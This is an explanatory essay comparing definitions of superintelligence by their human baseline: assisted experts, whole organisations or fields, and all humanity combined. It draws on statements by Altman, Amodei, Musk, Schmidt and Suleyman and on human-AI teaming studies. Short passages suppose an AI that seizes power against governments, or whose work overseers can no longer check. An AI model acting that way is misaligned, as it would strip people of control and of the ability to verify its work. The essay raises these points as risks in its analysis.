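Genewein and colleagues still compare AI with experts who have 2010 technology. Human obsolescence would be an awkward definition of superintelligence because it measures what people can add to the AI's work rather than how capable the AI is. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin toss, so a thousand experts couldn't improve even the crudest program's predictions. The obsolescence definition therefore works only for tasks that leave room for improvement.

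The definition could also be too strict. An AI architect might be far better than any human architect but still design a better house after talking to the family who will live in it. The family would add information about what they want, rather than skill in architecture. If that counts as a contribution, even an extremely capable AI might never meet the definition. Testers would have to decide which kinds of help count, and how small a difference "virtually the same" allows.

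### Whether people add anything

Researchers have run many experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. They usually find that people do better with AI than without it, but that the pair does worse than the better of the two alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. To compare experiments with different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

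*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that human-AI pairs beat their better member by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the losses came in decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake, and that pairs tended to do better at creating things such as text and images.

The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

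Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured how the AI did alone. In these, the human-AI pair scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. But the results closely match their 2024 findings, which rest on almost entirely different studies, so such errors are less likely to have produced the overall result.

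In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, some with only the usual reference tools and others with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion* reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

If humans may use the same AI they are being compared against, GPT-4 outperformed AI-assisted physicians at this diagnostic task. Few people would call it superintelligent in diagnosis on the basis of this result. The physicians were not chosen for being the best in the world, and they could have scored far higher by submitting GPT-4's answers. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

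A second trial by Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial designed to improve how clinicians and AI work together. Each of 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT made separate diagnoses, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with traditional tools averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial gives no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's results, though it doesn't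 establish that they worsened them, because the AI's lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that experiments like these underrate people. It reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 findings and finds that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers had been right. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI pairs tended to beat whichever of the two did better alone when experiments gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but tended to do worse when they gave explanations without feedback. The experiments being compared may differ in other ways, and the paper calls for trials that vary feedback directly.

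Dividing the work better may also help. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation across experiments. The result makes sense if each is better at some parts. For example, an AI that writes excellent code but misunderstands what customers want could still benefit from a human colleague who writes the specification and leaves the coding to the AI.

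These experiments don't test OpenAI's definition directly. Most participants were not among the smartest humans, who would be more likely to know something the AI doesn't. The tasks had to be ones that an AI could complete alone, so that there was an AI score for comparison. That excludes long projects on which AI still needs people to correct it, which are probably where people add the most. The experiments do show that a person given a better AI can still do worse than that AI alone, so an assisted human can be easier to beat than the definition seems to assume.

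### The case for this baseline

People already use AI at work, so comparing AI with unaided people is increasingly unrealistic. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant has to choose between an accountant who uses AI and the AI alone. If the accountant catches mistakes that the AI would miss and that would cost more than her salary, it pays to keep her, even if the AI would easily beat her in a test she took without AI.

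This comparison bears on whether AI will assist workers or replace them. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* suggests that the question of when AI will surpass humans at everything may matter most for this reason, and less for whether AI could take control of the world. Humans came to dominate other animals despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees, so an AI might dominate humans even if people with AI assistants still outperformed it at some jobs.

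This baseline also rules out calling an AI superintelligent because of an advantage that people can easily acquire. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any unaided mathematician, but it has never made mathematicians unnecessary, because they can buy calculators. Similarly, an AI that beats people only until they get access to a similar AI has a temporary lead. To beat people who have good AI, it must do something that neither they nor their AI can do.

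The people who supervise an advanced AI system will usually have other AI systems to help them check its work. If the system can outperform them even with this help, they may no longer be able to tell whether its work is sound. A system that could outperform them only when they worked without AI would be much less worrying.

### Why nobody can fix it in advance

This baseline's weakness is that it depends on future technology. Someone who predicts superintelligence by 2030 under OpenAI's definition has to predict both how good the best AI will be in 2030 and how much people will achieve with the AI assistants they have by then. Two forecasters could agree about how good the best AI will be and still give dates years apart because they disagree about how much assistants will help people. Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing AI with the best humans of 2021.

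The baseline could even fall if people come to rely on AI and let their own skills decline, because they would have less to contribute when it makes a mistake. A system could then qualify as superintelligent without having improved. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their findings don't establish how working with AI affects skills in the long run, so it is unclear how large this effect might be.

The definition would be much easier to apply if it named a date, a model and a budget. For example, it might compare a new system with the best specialists in each field, each allowed to use any AI on public sale on 6 April 2026 and spend up to $10,000 a task on it. Testers could then apply the same standard in 2028 and 2030 if the companies kept the old models running. But by 2030 few people would still be working with the assistants of 2026, so an employer would learn little from a comparison with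 people who were.

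## Better than a company or a whole field of experts

OpenAI compared AI with a corporation three years before it chose the smartest humans as its baseline. Its post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations".

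The remark about AGI is the closest thing in the post to a definition of superintelligence. The sentence about experts and corporations is a hedged forecast, but it is also the post's clearest description of how capable such systems would be.

OpenAI's forecast requires AI to meet one bar for skill and another for output. A tester can look for skill in a single copy of an AI, but output depends just as much on how many copies are running. An AI that knew more tax law than any accountant but ran on one laptop would have expert skill and very little output. A million copies of a simple, reliable clerical program might process as much paperwork as a large insurer without exceeding expert skill at anything. The forecast's plural "AI systems" leaves open whether one system must meet both bars or whether the work of many separate systems counts together.

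The size of "one of today's largest corporations" also depends on whether one counts employees or profit. In 2023 Walmart had about 2.1 million employees and Apple about 160,000, but Apple made several times as much profit. An AI that replaced everyone at Apple would do less than a tenth as many jobs as one that replaced everyone at Walmart, where much of the work is moving goods.

In an online discussion of the post, one critic called the corporation comparison a euphemism. The critic asked why OpenAI hadn't written of AI that could quickly bring about thousands of years of progress at today's rate, and whether the company feared that nobody would take this seriously. An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the post replied that they weren't fond of the comparison, but that it wasn't a euphemism. The employee argued that large corporations are extremely capable, and that most people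 would find it crazy to hear that computers could soon match them. The critic still doubted that the post's authors thought the comparison described superintelligence well.

The critic had a point, because the world already has many large corporations and one more would change it only modestly. One more would hardly justify the post's main proposal, an international authority that inspects AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. But a company that could run software equivalent to a large corporation could probably create ten more by buying computers, and that would justify inspections.

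### Altman's tests by job

Altman has since described superintelligence by the jobs it could do. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him what superintelligence means and how anyone would know it had arrived. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he imagined a system that could do "better AI research than say the whole OpenAI research team" and also "do a better job running OpenAI than I could". He said a system that outperformed the research team, him and people in other jobs "would feel like superintelligence to me".

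This is an informal test rather than a definition, and it mixes a collective baseline with an individual one. The research team is a large group, but running OpenAI is one person's job. An AI could do that job better than Altman and still need thousands of employees to carry out its decisions.

For the research half of the test, Altman described letting the AI decide which experiments to run on OpenAI's own chips, so both sides would have the same computers. The AI could pass by choosing better experiments without running more of them. OpenAI could try this, for instance, by giving the AI half of its chips and the research team the other half for six months. The researchers would presumably use AI too, so the baseline would rise as their tools improved.

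The management half is harder to test. If OpenAI's board put an AI in charge and the company had a good year, nobody could know how Altman would have done in the same year.

*Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports Altman's claim, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, that a superintelligence could run a major company better "than any executive, certainly me". Outlook Business reports that he also expected it to outperform top scientists at research. His baseline for management had risen from himself to the best executive. His baseline for research seems to have fallen from a whole team to leading individuals, although a paraphrase in a news report is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

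Altman also qualified the claim about executives by saying that superintelligence would reach this ability "at some point on its development curve", so an AI might count as superintelligent before it could run a company. In the same speech he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Anyone who treats the chief executive's job as the test may therefore expect superintelligence later than Altman does, even if they agree with him about how fast AI will improve.

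### A country of geniuses

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*) and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

One instance of powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and it can work without supervision on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes may hold it back.

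The definition also covers how many copies of the model can run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same computers to run millions of copies. These can work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of copies trained for particular tasks. Amodei sums up the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

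The baseline for a single instance is not entirely consistent. It is a Nobel Prize winner for "pure intelligence", but "the most capable humans in the world" for work done through a computer. The difference is large outside a laureate's own field. A Nobel-winning chemist may write mediocre novels, and an AI that wrote slightly better ones would still be far worse than the best novelists.

The definition doesn't require the AI to beat an organisation, so any claim that it would has to rest on the number of copies and their speed. A million instances at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, which is roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world. How much they achieved would depend on how well they worked together. Copies of one model might share blind spots and all miss the same mistake in a proof. A large group of human mathematicians would be more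 likely to catch it, because they trained in different places and disagree about a good deal.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in late January (Fortune, 2026), Amodei also asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears in about 2027. The definition hadn't changed since 2024, but the geniuses in this thought experiment are more impressive than it requires.

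| | Definition of powerful AI | Thought experiment of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist |
| Number | Millions of instances | 50 million people |
| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Ten cognitive actions for every human one |

Fifty million people, about the population of South Korea, would do the thinking of 500 million if each thought ten times as fast as a human. A system could meet the definition with a small fraction of that, so someone who remembers only the thought experiment will think the bar is higher than it is.

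Amodei still writes of "Powerful AI" and the country of geniuses in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects them if AI keeps improving with added computing power for another year or two.

Amodei doesn't call this system "superintelligence", though he does use the adjective. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a passage from the January essay about the dangers of giving everyone a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". There, a single copy counts as superintelligent without the rest of the country. Other writers treat "powerful AI" and "superintelligence" as equivalent. Lockwood lists the first as Anthropic's name for the second, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, substitutes "superintelligence" when he criticises Anthropic for racing to build it.

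### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed definition of superintelligence that uses an organisation as its baseline. They define AGI as roughly as intelligent as one median human across most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks and median only at its weaker ones, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects. To count as superintelligence, a system must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. This is similar to the top level in Levels of AGI, except that the comparison there is with individuals.

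Genewein and colleagues compare the system with a crowd, so they don't have to decide whether a million instances count as one mind or many. They treat intelligence as a continuous scale, like the average performance over all computable tasks that Legg and Hutter proposed, and want only a wide gap on it between AGI and superintelligence, not an exact line.

To illustrate this gap, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. About as many people work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably outperform these experts, for example by finishing ten or more times as fast.

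Suppose there are 20,000 experts. Over ten years they do 200,000 person-years of work, which an AI ten times as fast as the whole group would have to match in a year or less. If the work divided perfectly, 200,000 expert-level instances could do this at human speed, or 2,000 instances at 100 times human speed. Amodei's country of geniuses has far more capacity. A million instances at ten times human speed would do 200,000 person-years of thinking in about a week.

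Some of the work could not be divided, because some steps have to wait for others. A chemist can't purify a compound before someone has made it, however many chemists there are. Faster instances would finish such a sequence sooner, whereas extra copies at human speed would mostly be idle. The 20,000 instances that most closely resemble the human team, each working ten times as fast, might therefore be more useful than 200,000 at human speed, although both groups have the same total capacity.

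Experiments are a harder limit because, as Genewein and colleagues note, those that a computer can't simulate accurately have to run in real time, however intelligent the system that designs them. If the experts spent four of their ten years waiting for results, an AI that did all the thinking instantly but needed the same experiments would finish only 2.5 times as fast. Drug development is an extreme case. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. An AI that designed a drug in an afternoon would still have to wait for that process, unless regulators changed it.

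A tenfold gain in speed therefore can't be required on every task, because no system could achieve it in medicine. It makes more sense to count the AI as superior if it either finishes sooner or produces a better result. It could spend the same eight years on trials as its human rivals and still outperform them with a drug that worked twice as well.

They have some grounds for saying that a system that only matched experts, but in a broad range of fields, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. No person is an expert in everything, and a company that could copy such a system would have a ready supply of experts in any field.

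Running many copies of an ordinary AGI might produce a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues suppose that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, keeps growing tenfold a year while the models stop improving. A company that starts with 1,000 instances of a human-level AGI could then run 100 million five years later, or a million at 100 times the speed. They ask whether this would amount to superintelligence and leave the question open.

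Large numbers alone probably wouldn't make up for lower ability on some tasks. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. A million AIs with median human ability might similarly do worse at physics than a few good physicists.

But AIs don't have to stay at the median. A hospital that wants a hundred surgeons has to wait years for each of them to train. A company could train one AI instance as a specialist, perhaps on many lifetimes of simulated practice, and then copy it with everything it had learned. Genewein and colleagues count such copying among the main advantages of digital intelligence, along with the ability of similar instances to share what they learn directly. For AI, there could therefore be little difference between having many average workers and having many experts,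 provided that the average system can learn to be an expert at all.

### Collective human expertise

Aguirre also uses a collective baseline, but he starts from a much more capable AGI. In Keep the Future Human he defines superintelligence as a system that far surpasses human capabilities in every domain, "outperforming collective human expertise". It may do so in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures".

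The "and/or" makes this definition easier to meet. A system whose answers were no better than those of a field's experts might qualify because it produced them in an hour instead of a year. But Aguirre's "far surpassing" sets a margin, and his definition covers "all" domains, while that of Genewein and colleagues covers "virtually all".

Aguirre's definition doesn't specify whose expertise is in the collective, which could be a team, a research field or all of humanity. The March 2025 version of his essay *Keep the Future Human* doesn't settle this. It says superintelligent systems could supplant "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole", and supplanting a company is very different from supplanting a civilisation. But the sentence is a warning about consequences, and he may not have meant it to set a baseline.

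Aguirre counts much of what others describe as superintelligence as AGI. He says full AGI has the kind of intelligence that large groups of top experts would have together, and he thinks it could run a company. In a research hospital, or several at once, it could analyse incoming patient data, read every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, manage clinical trials and plan staff shifts, all at least as well as the hospital's top specialists. Aguirre might therefore consider an AI only an AGI even if it passed Altman's test by running OpenAI better than Altman does.

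Aguirre says a superintelligence must be able to perform "intellectual feats" that no collection of humans could. He compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation, but this comparison offers no test. He more usefully describes the bare minimum as a large number of fast, well-coordinated AGIs, and cites Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a footnote.

### The case for this baseline

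The best individual's ability is a poor measure of what people can do together, and people solve their largest problems in groups. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its peak. No single engineer could have designed the rocket, the guidance computer and the spacesuits. An AI that was a better engineer than any of them, but could do only one engineer's work, would not have got anyone to the Moon.

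Comparing AI with a group of people also makes sense because companies can run many copies of a model at once, which a comparison between one copy and one person leaves out. If a law firm had to compete with 10,000 copies of an AI lawyer, having a partner who was better than any single copy would help it little.

Organisations would also stand in the way of an AI that tried to seize power, or of a person who used one to do so. Armies, police forces and security agencies have often dealt with very clever individuals. This is why Amodei's thought experiment is about a national security adviser. An AI might have to surpass large organisations, not just every individual, to defeat a competent government.

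This is a reason to care about the collective bar, but concern about AI shouldn't wait until a system meets it. An AI well below that bar could cause serious harm by helping someone make a weapon, and could put a great many people out of work, since most employers replace workers one job at a time.

### A contest nobody can hold

Lockwood's complaint that superintelligence is "easy to define, hard to concretely assess" applies especially to this baseline. Hiring 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion, to test the AI on just one problem, and the AI would be ten years out of date by the time they finished. Testing it on "virtually all tasks" would require many more such teams. The experts would also have to forget whatever they had learned since 2010, and the biologists would have to work without CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012.

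Genewein and colleagues call their groups hypothetical, so they presumably never expected anyone to assemble one. Their illustration still gives a useful sense of scale. But two people who accept it could disagree about whether a particular system meets the standard, because each would have to guess how well the experts would do.

A cheaper test would use a problem that a field has already solved. Researchers could train an AI only on what people had written before the solution was found, give it the problem, and see how long it took. In her interview with Altman, Abram similarly asked when a system that knew all of physics up to 1899 would come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Altman suspected that large advances in science would usually need new instruments and experiments, and a model confined to old texts could not carry out experiments. It might also fail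 because it would have much less text to learn from than a modern model. If it succeeded, it would have beaten a real field, whose members competed and duplicated one another's work, rather than the well-coordinated one that Genewein and colleagues imagine.

Testers could instead use problems that a field has tried and failed to solve. If hundreds of mathematicians have worked on a conjecture for decades and an AI proves it in a week, the AI has in one sense outperformed all of them. But it started with everything those mathematicians discovered, including which approaches don't work, and the last step may have been easier than the earlier ones. A developer may also announce the few problems its AI solved without mentioning the hundreds it didn't.

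Small contests would avoid some of these difficulties. An evaluator could give the same month-long problem to one expert, a team of ten and a team of a hundred, and compare each result with that of an AI given a fixed computing budget. If the AI's lead shrank quickly as the teams grew, a large enough organisation could probably still beat it. If the lead barely changed, this would be some evidence that the AI could beat much larger groups, though results from a hundred people over a month may be a poor guide to what 20,000 could do in ten years.

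## Smarter than all humans combined

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has publicly compared AI with all living humans combined at least six times since March 2024. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has defined superintelligence by the same comparison, and Suleyman told Bloomberg that the whole industry does. There are several ways to combine 8 billion people, and some make a much harder baseline to beat than others.

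### Musk's two dates

In March 2024 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would "match any person" by 2029. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*, Elon Musk replied on X that AI would probably be smarter than "any single human" the next year and smarter than "all humans combined" by 2029, the same year Kurzweil had given.

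Musk has distinguished between these two milestones ever since. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would pass "any one human" around the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) paraphrased the rest of his forecast as AI smarter than "every human on earth" within five years. The paraphrase is ambiguous, because "every human" could mean each person individually, for which Musk had just given a much earlier date. In October 2024, at a summit in Riyadh, he predicted that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything a human can. Fortune (2024) reported that he expected AI to take probably three more years to do what "all humans can do combined".

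In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. He was a little less definite at Davos later that month, according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

| | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than everyone combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, post on X | 2025 | By 2029 |
| April 2024, interview with Tangen | Around the end of 2025 | By 2029, in Fortune's paraphrase |
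| October 2024, Riyadh | 2025 or 2026 | Probably three years later |
| January 2026, Davos | 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, again around 2031 (*Elon Musk on AI*, transcript, 2026).

None of the quoted forecasts contains the word "superintelligence". Musk's forecast for 2025 failed by his own account, since at Davos he still expected AI to overtake any one person in the future. Between March 2024 and January 2026, both of his dates became a year or two later, so the gap between them stayed at about four years. Fortune warned in 2024 that his predictions are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell, and xAI sells a chatbot called Grok.

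Musk gave no calculation at Davos to support a four-year gap, but a rough one gives a similar figure. A million instances of Amodei's powerful AI could do the thinking of ten million people, and the world population is about 800 times that. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues suppose in one of their examples, AI would make up the difference in just under three years. This assumes that AI only has to do more total thinking than humanity to beat everyone combined.

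It also assumes that all the instances count together. "AI" in Musk's forecasts could mean a single system or all the AI in the world. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* uses the plural "artificial-intelligence systems" when paraphrasing him. If he meant several systems, they could belong to rival companies and never work together.

### Schmidt's sum of everyone

In July 2025, Schmidt wrote on LinkedIn: "Superintelligence is intelligence beyond the sum of all humans" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*). That autumn, on stage in Saudi Arabia with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs, he defined it as intelligence "equal to the sum of everyone", then added "or even better than all humans" (Moonshots Podcast, 2025, *moonshots ep206 eric schmidt feifei li superintelligence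 transcript*). An AI that exactly matched humanity's combined intelligence would meet the autumn definition but not the July one.

Li said she agreed with Schmidt, but she restated the definition as AI "better than any human". She said some of today's AI already meets this standard because it can translate between dozens of languages, which almost no person can do. Such AI may still fall short of Schmidt's definition, because a program that translates fifty languages can outdo any single translator while the world's translators together know those fifty and many more.

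Schmidt had also co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang later took charge of Meta's superintelligence lab. The paper defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". "Humans" here most naturally means individual people, so an AI that its owner could afford to run in only a few copies might satisfy the definition and still fall well short of all humans combined. A government that planned around the paper's definition would have to act sooner than one that waited for AI to meet the LinkedIn definition.

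Schmidt mostly reports other people's predictions of when computers will be smarter than all humans combined. He calls these predictions the "San Francisco consensus" because the people who believe them live there. In one talk, transcribed in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said the consensus was that computers would be "smarter than the sum of humans" within six years. On stage with Li, he said the consensus was three to four years, but that he expected it to take longer because real superintelligence probably needs another breakthrough in algorithms.

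### Four meanings of "combined"

Nobody has a rule for adding up the intelligence of many people. Public statements compare AI with humanity as a whole in at least four different ways.

| Meaning | What the AI must exceed | Wordings that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Summed output | The total of everyone's separate work | Schmidt's "sum of all humans"; Musk's "sum of human intelligence" |
| Best joint effort | What everyone could achieve by cooperating | Suleyman to Bloomberg; Musk in Riyadh |
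| Share of thinking capacity | Half of the world's total | Altman in February 2026 |
| Doing what no human has done | Everything people have managed so far | Altman in September 2025; Schmidt on proofs |

Total output is the easiest reading of "the sum of all humans" to measure, but a fast, mediocre machine can beat it. Machines have already done so at some tasks. In 2016 Google said that its translation service handled more than 100 billion words a day. A professional might translate 2,500, so keeping up would have taken 40 million translators, far more than there are. Nobody called Google Translate superintelligent, because many of its translations were poor.

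A group can achieve much more or much less together than its members' summed output suggests. Suppose ten students each solve three puzzles from a set of ten, for a total of 30 solutions. If they all solved the same three, pooling their answers gives them only three solved puzzles. If they solved different ones, they may have all ten. An AI that solved six would beat the first group but lose to a group that had all ten, although both groups produced 30 solutions.

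Suleyman's phrase, "perform better than all humans combined, at all tasks", is best read as referring to people working together, because it compares performance one task at a time. How much higher this bar is than the best individual depends on the task. Billions of people could search the ocean floor far better than any one of them could. They probably couldn't write a better sonnet than the best living poet, so for sonnets "all humans combined" may be no harder to beat than one person. The phrase also doesn't specify whether all of humanity works on one task at a time or divides its labor, with some people growing food while others try to cure cancer.

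In his New Delhi speech of February 2026, recorded in a Dailymotion video, Altman said that data centres might hold more than half of the world's "intellectual capacity" before 2029. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* reports that he called the claim extraordinary and accepted that it could be wrong, but thought it deserved serious consideration.

If *A* is the capacity of the world's AI and *H* is the capacity of its people, the share of total capacity in data centres is *A* / (*A* + *H*), which passes one half when *A* exceeds *H*. This can happen without any single system being especially clever. If a firm with ten accountants installs software that can do the work of eleven, the software provides more than half of the firm's accounting capacity. But a client with an unusual tax problem may still need the best of the ten accountants.

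Computing power is the obvious unit for comparing brains with chips, but nobody knows how much of it is needed to match a brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. At one chip per brain, matching 8 billion people would take 5,600 gigawatts, which is more than all the world's power stations produce. At Carlsmith's lowest figure, it would take 80 million chips and 56 gigawatts, which is less than the extra 92 gigawatts that Schmidt said the United States is expected to need for AI. Newer chips do more per watt, but Altman's date could still be reasonable or far too early, depending on how much computing power it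 takes to match a brain.

In September 2025, five months before the New Delhi speech, Altman suggested a test that does not require adding up human intelligence. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). This test is informal, like his one about running OpenAI, and the phrase "start to feel like" commits him to very little.

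The phrase "on their own" is the difficult part of the test to apply. Galileo needed a telescope to discover Jupiter's moons, but the telescope wasn't intelligent. For the test to measure intelligence, the AI has to contribute ideas as well as speed or instruments. "Cannot" is also a much stronger condition than "have not". If an AI finds a new antibiotic next year, human chemists might have found it without the AI in 2035. The best evidence that humans could not make a discovery would be a long record of good researchers trying and failing, which exists for famous conjectures in mathematics but not for most of science. Whether any AI of 2026 has passed therefore depends on the details of particular discoveries.

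Schmidt has proposed a version of this test for mathematics. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (redasadki.me, 2025) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could prove something we know to be true with a proof that no human can understand, and that "even all of us together cannot understand it". People could still know the result was true if a simple, trusted program had checked every step.

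In 2016, a program that nobody considers superintelligent may have come close to passing Schmidt's test. The computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used it to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about right-angled triangles. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to 25 kilobytes each, or a few thousand words, which they could read in an afternoon. Even then, probably nobody would understand why the result was true. Schmidt presumably has in mind a proof whose ideas are too deep for people, rather than one that is too long, so his test would have to distinguish the two.

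### Suleyman's several baselines

Suleyman used at least four baselines in about six weeks at the end of 2025, so a reader who saw only one would misjudge what he meant elsewhere.

| Source | What he was describing | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, 6 November | Superintelligence in general | "Far beyond" human performance |
| Essay, 6 November | What Microsoft does not want to build | "All humans at all tasks" |
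| Essay, 6 November | Medical superintelligence | Doctors |
| Podcast, 14 November | AGI and superintelligence | Roughly the same for both |
| Bloomberg, December | The industry's meaning | "All humans combined, at all tasks" |

In the essay, Suleyman says that a superintelligence would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, and so would keep improving far past human level "across all conceivable activities". He contrasts this with "humanist superintelligence", which would stay under human control and tend to specialise in particular fields. Microsoft's version is therefore not meant to fit his general description of superintelligence. He also says that Microsoft is trying to avoid AI designed "to beat all humans at all tasks", a phrase that could refer to people individually or together.

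The essay's main example of a specialised system is medical superintelligence, which he expects in the next few years. He says it will have "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", the level many other writers require of AGI. As evidence, he cites Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which solved 85% of the Case Challenges in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. These ask readers to diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. He says human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order more expensive tests.

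This is an impressive lead over individual doctors, but it doesn't establish a lead over doctors combined. If ten doctors each solved 20% of the cases, and their successes were statistically independent, at least one of them would be right in 89% of cases, slightly more than MAI-DxO. A real group would do worse, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone and the group would still have to recognise the right answer. Suleyman also gives a much lower pass rate, in the low single digits, for specialists in the relevant field. At 3% each, at least one of ten independent doctors would be right in only about a quarter of cases. In his essay, "medical superintelligence" means beating individual doctors, not doctors combined.

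In *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), a podcast transcript published by The Singju Post and dated 14 November, Suleyman called AGI "a step before maybe superintelligence" but added that people use the terms "fairly interchangeably". He then said that human-level performance at most tasks was quite likely within five years. A listener who treated the two terms as interchangeable might conclude that he expected superintelligence by 2030.

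In December he told Bloomberg that superintelligence "in the industry today" means a system that can learn any new task and beat all humans combined at all of them, which he called "a very high bar". He was describing other people's usage, and said he preferred his own humanist framing. His account was only partly accurate. Schmidt's definition fits it, and *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) similarly describes systems potentially "wiser than all of humanity combined". But the AI Futures Project's baseline is the best human at each task, and the definition OpenAI published four months later uses the smartest humans with AI assistance.

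Bloomberg changed the wording again when it promoted the same interview. Its podcast page, *Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley*, describes his team's job as creating an AI that can "outperform humans at all tasks". This description omits "combined" and resembles the kind of AI he had written that Microsoft was not trying to build.

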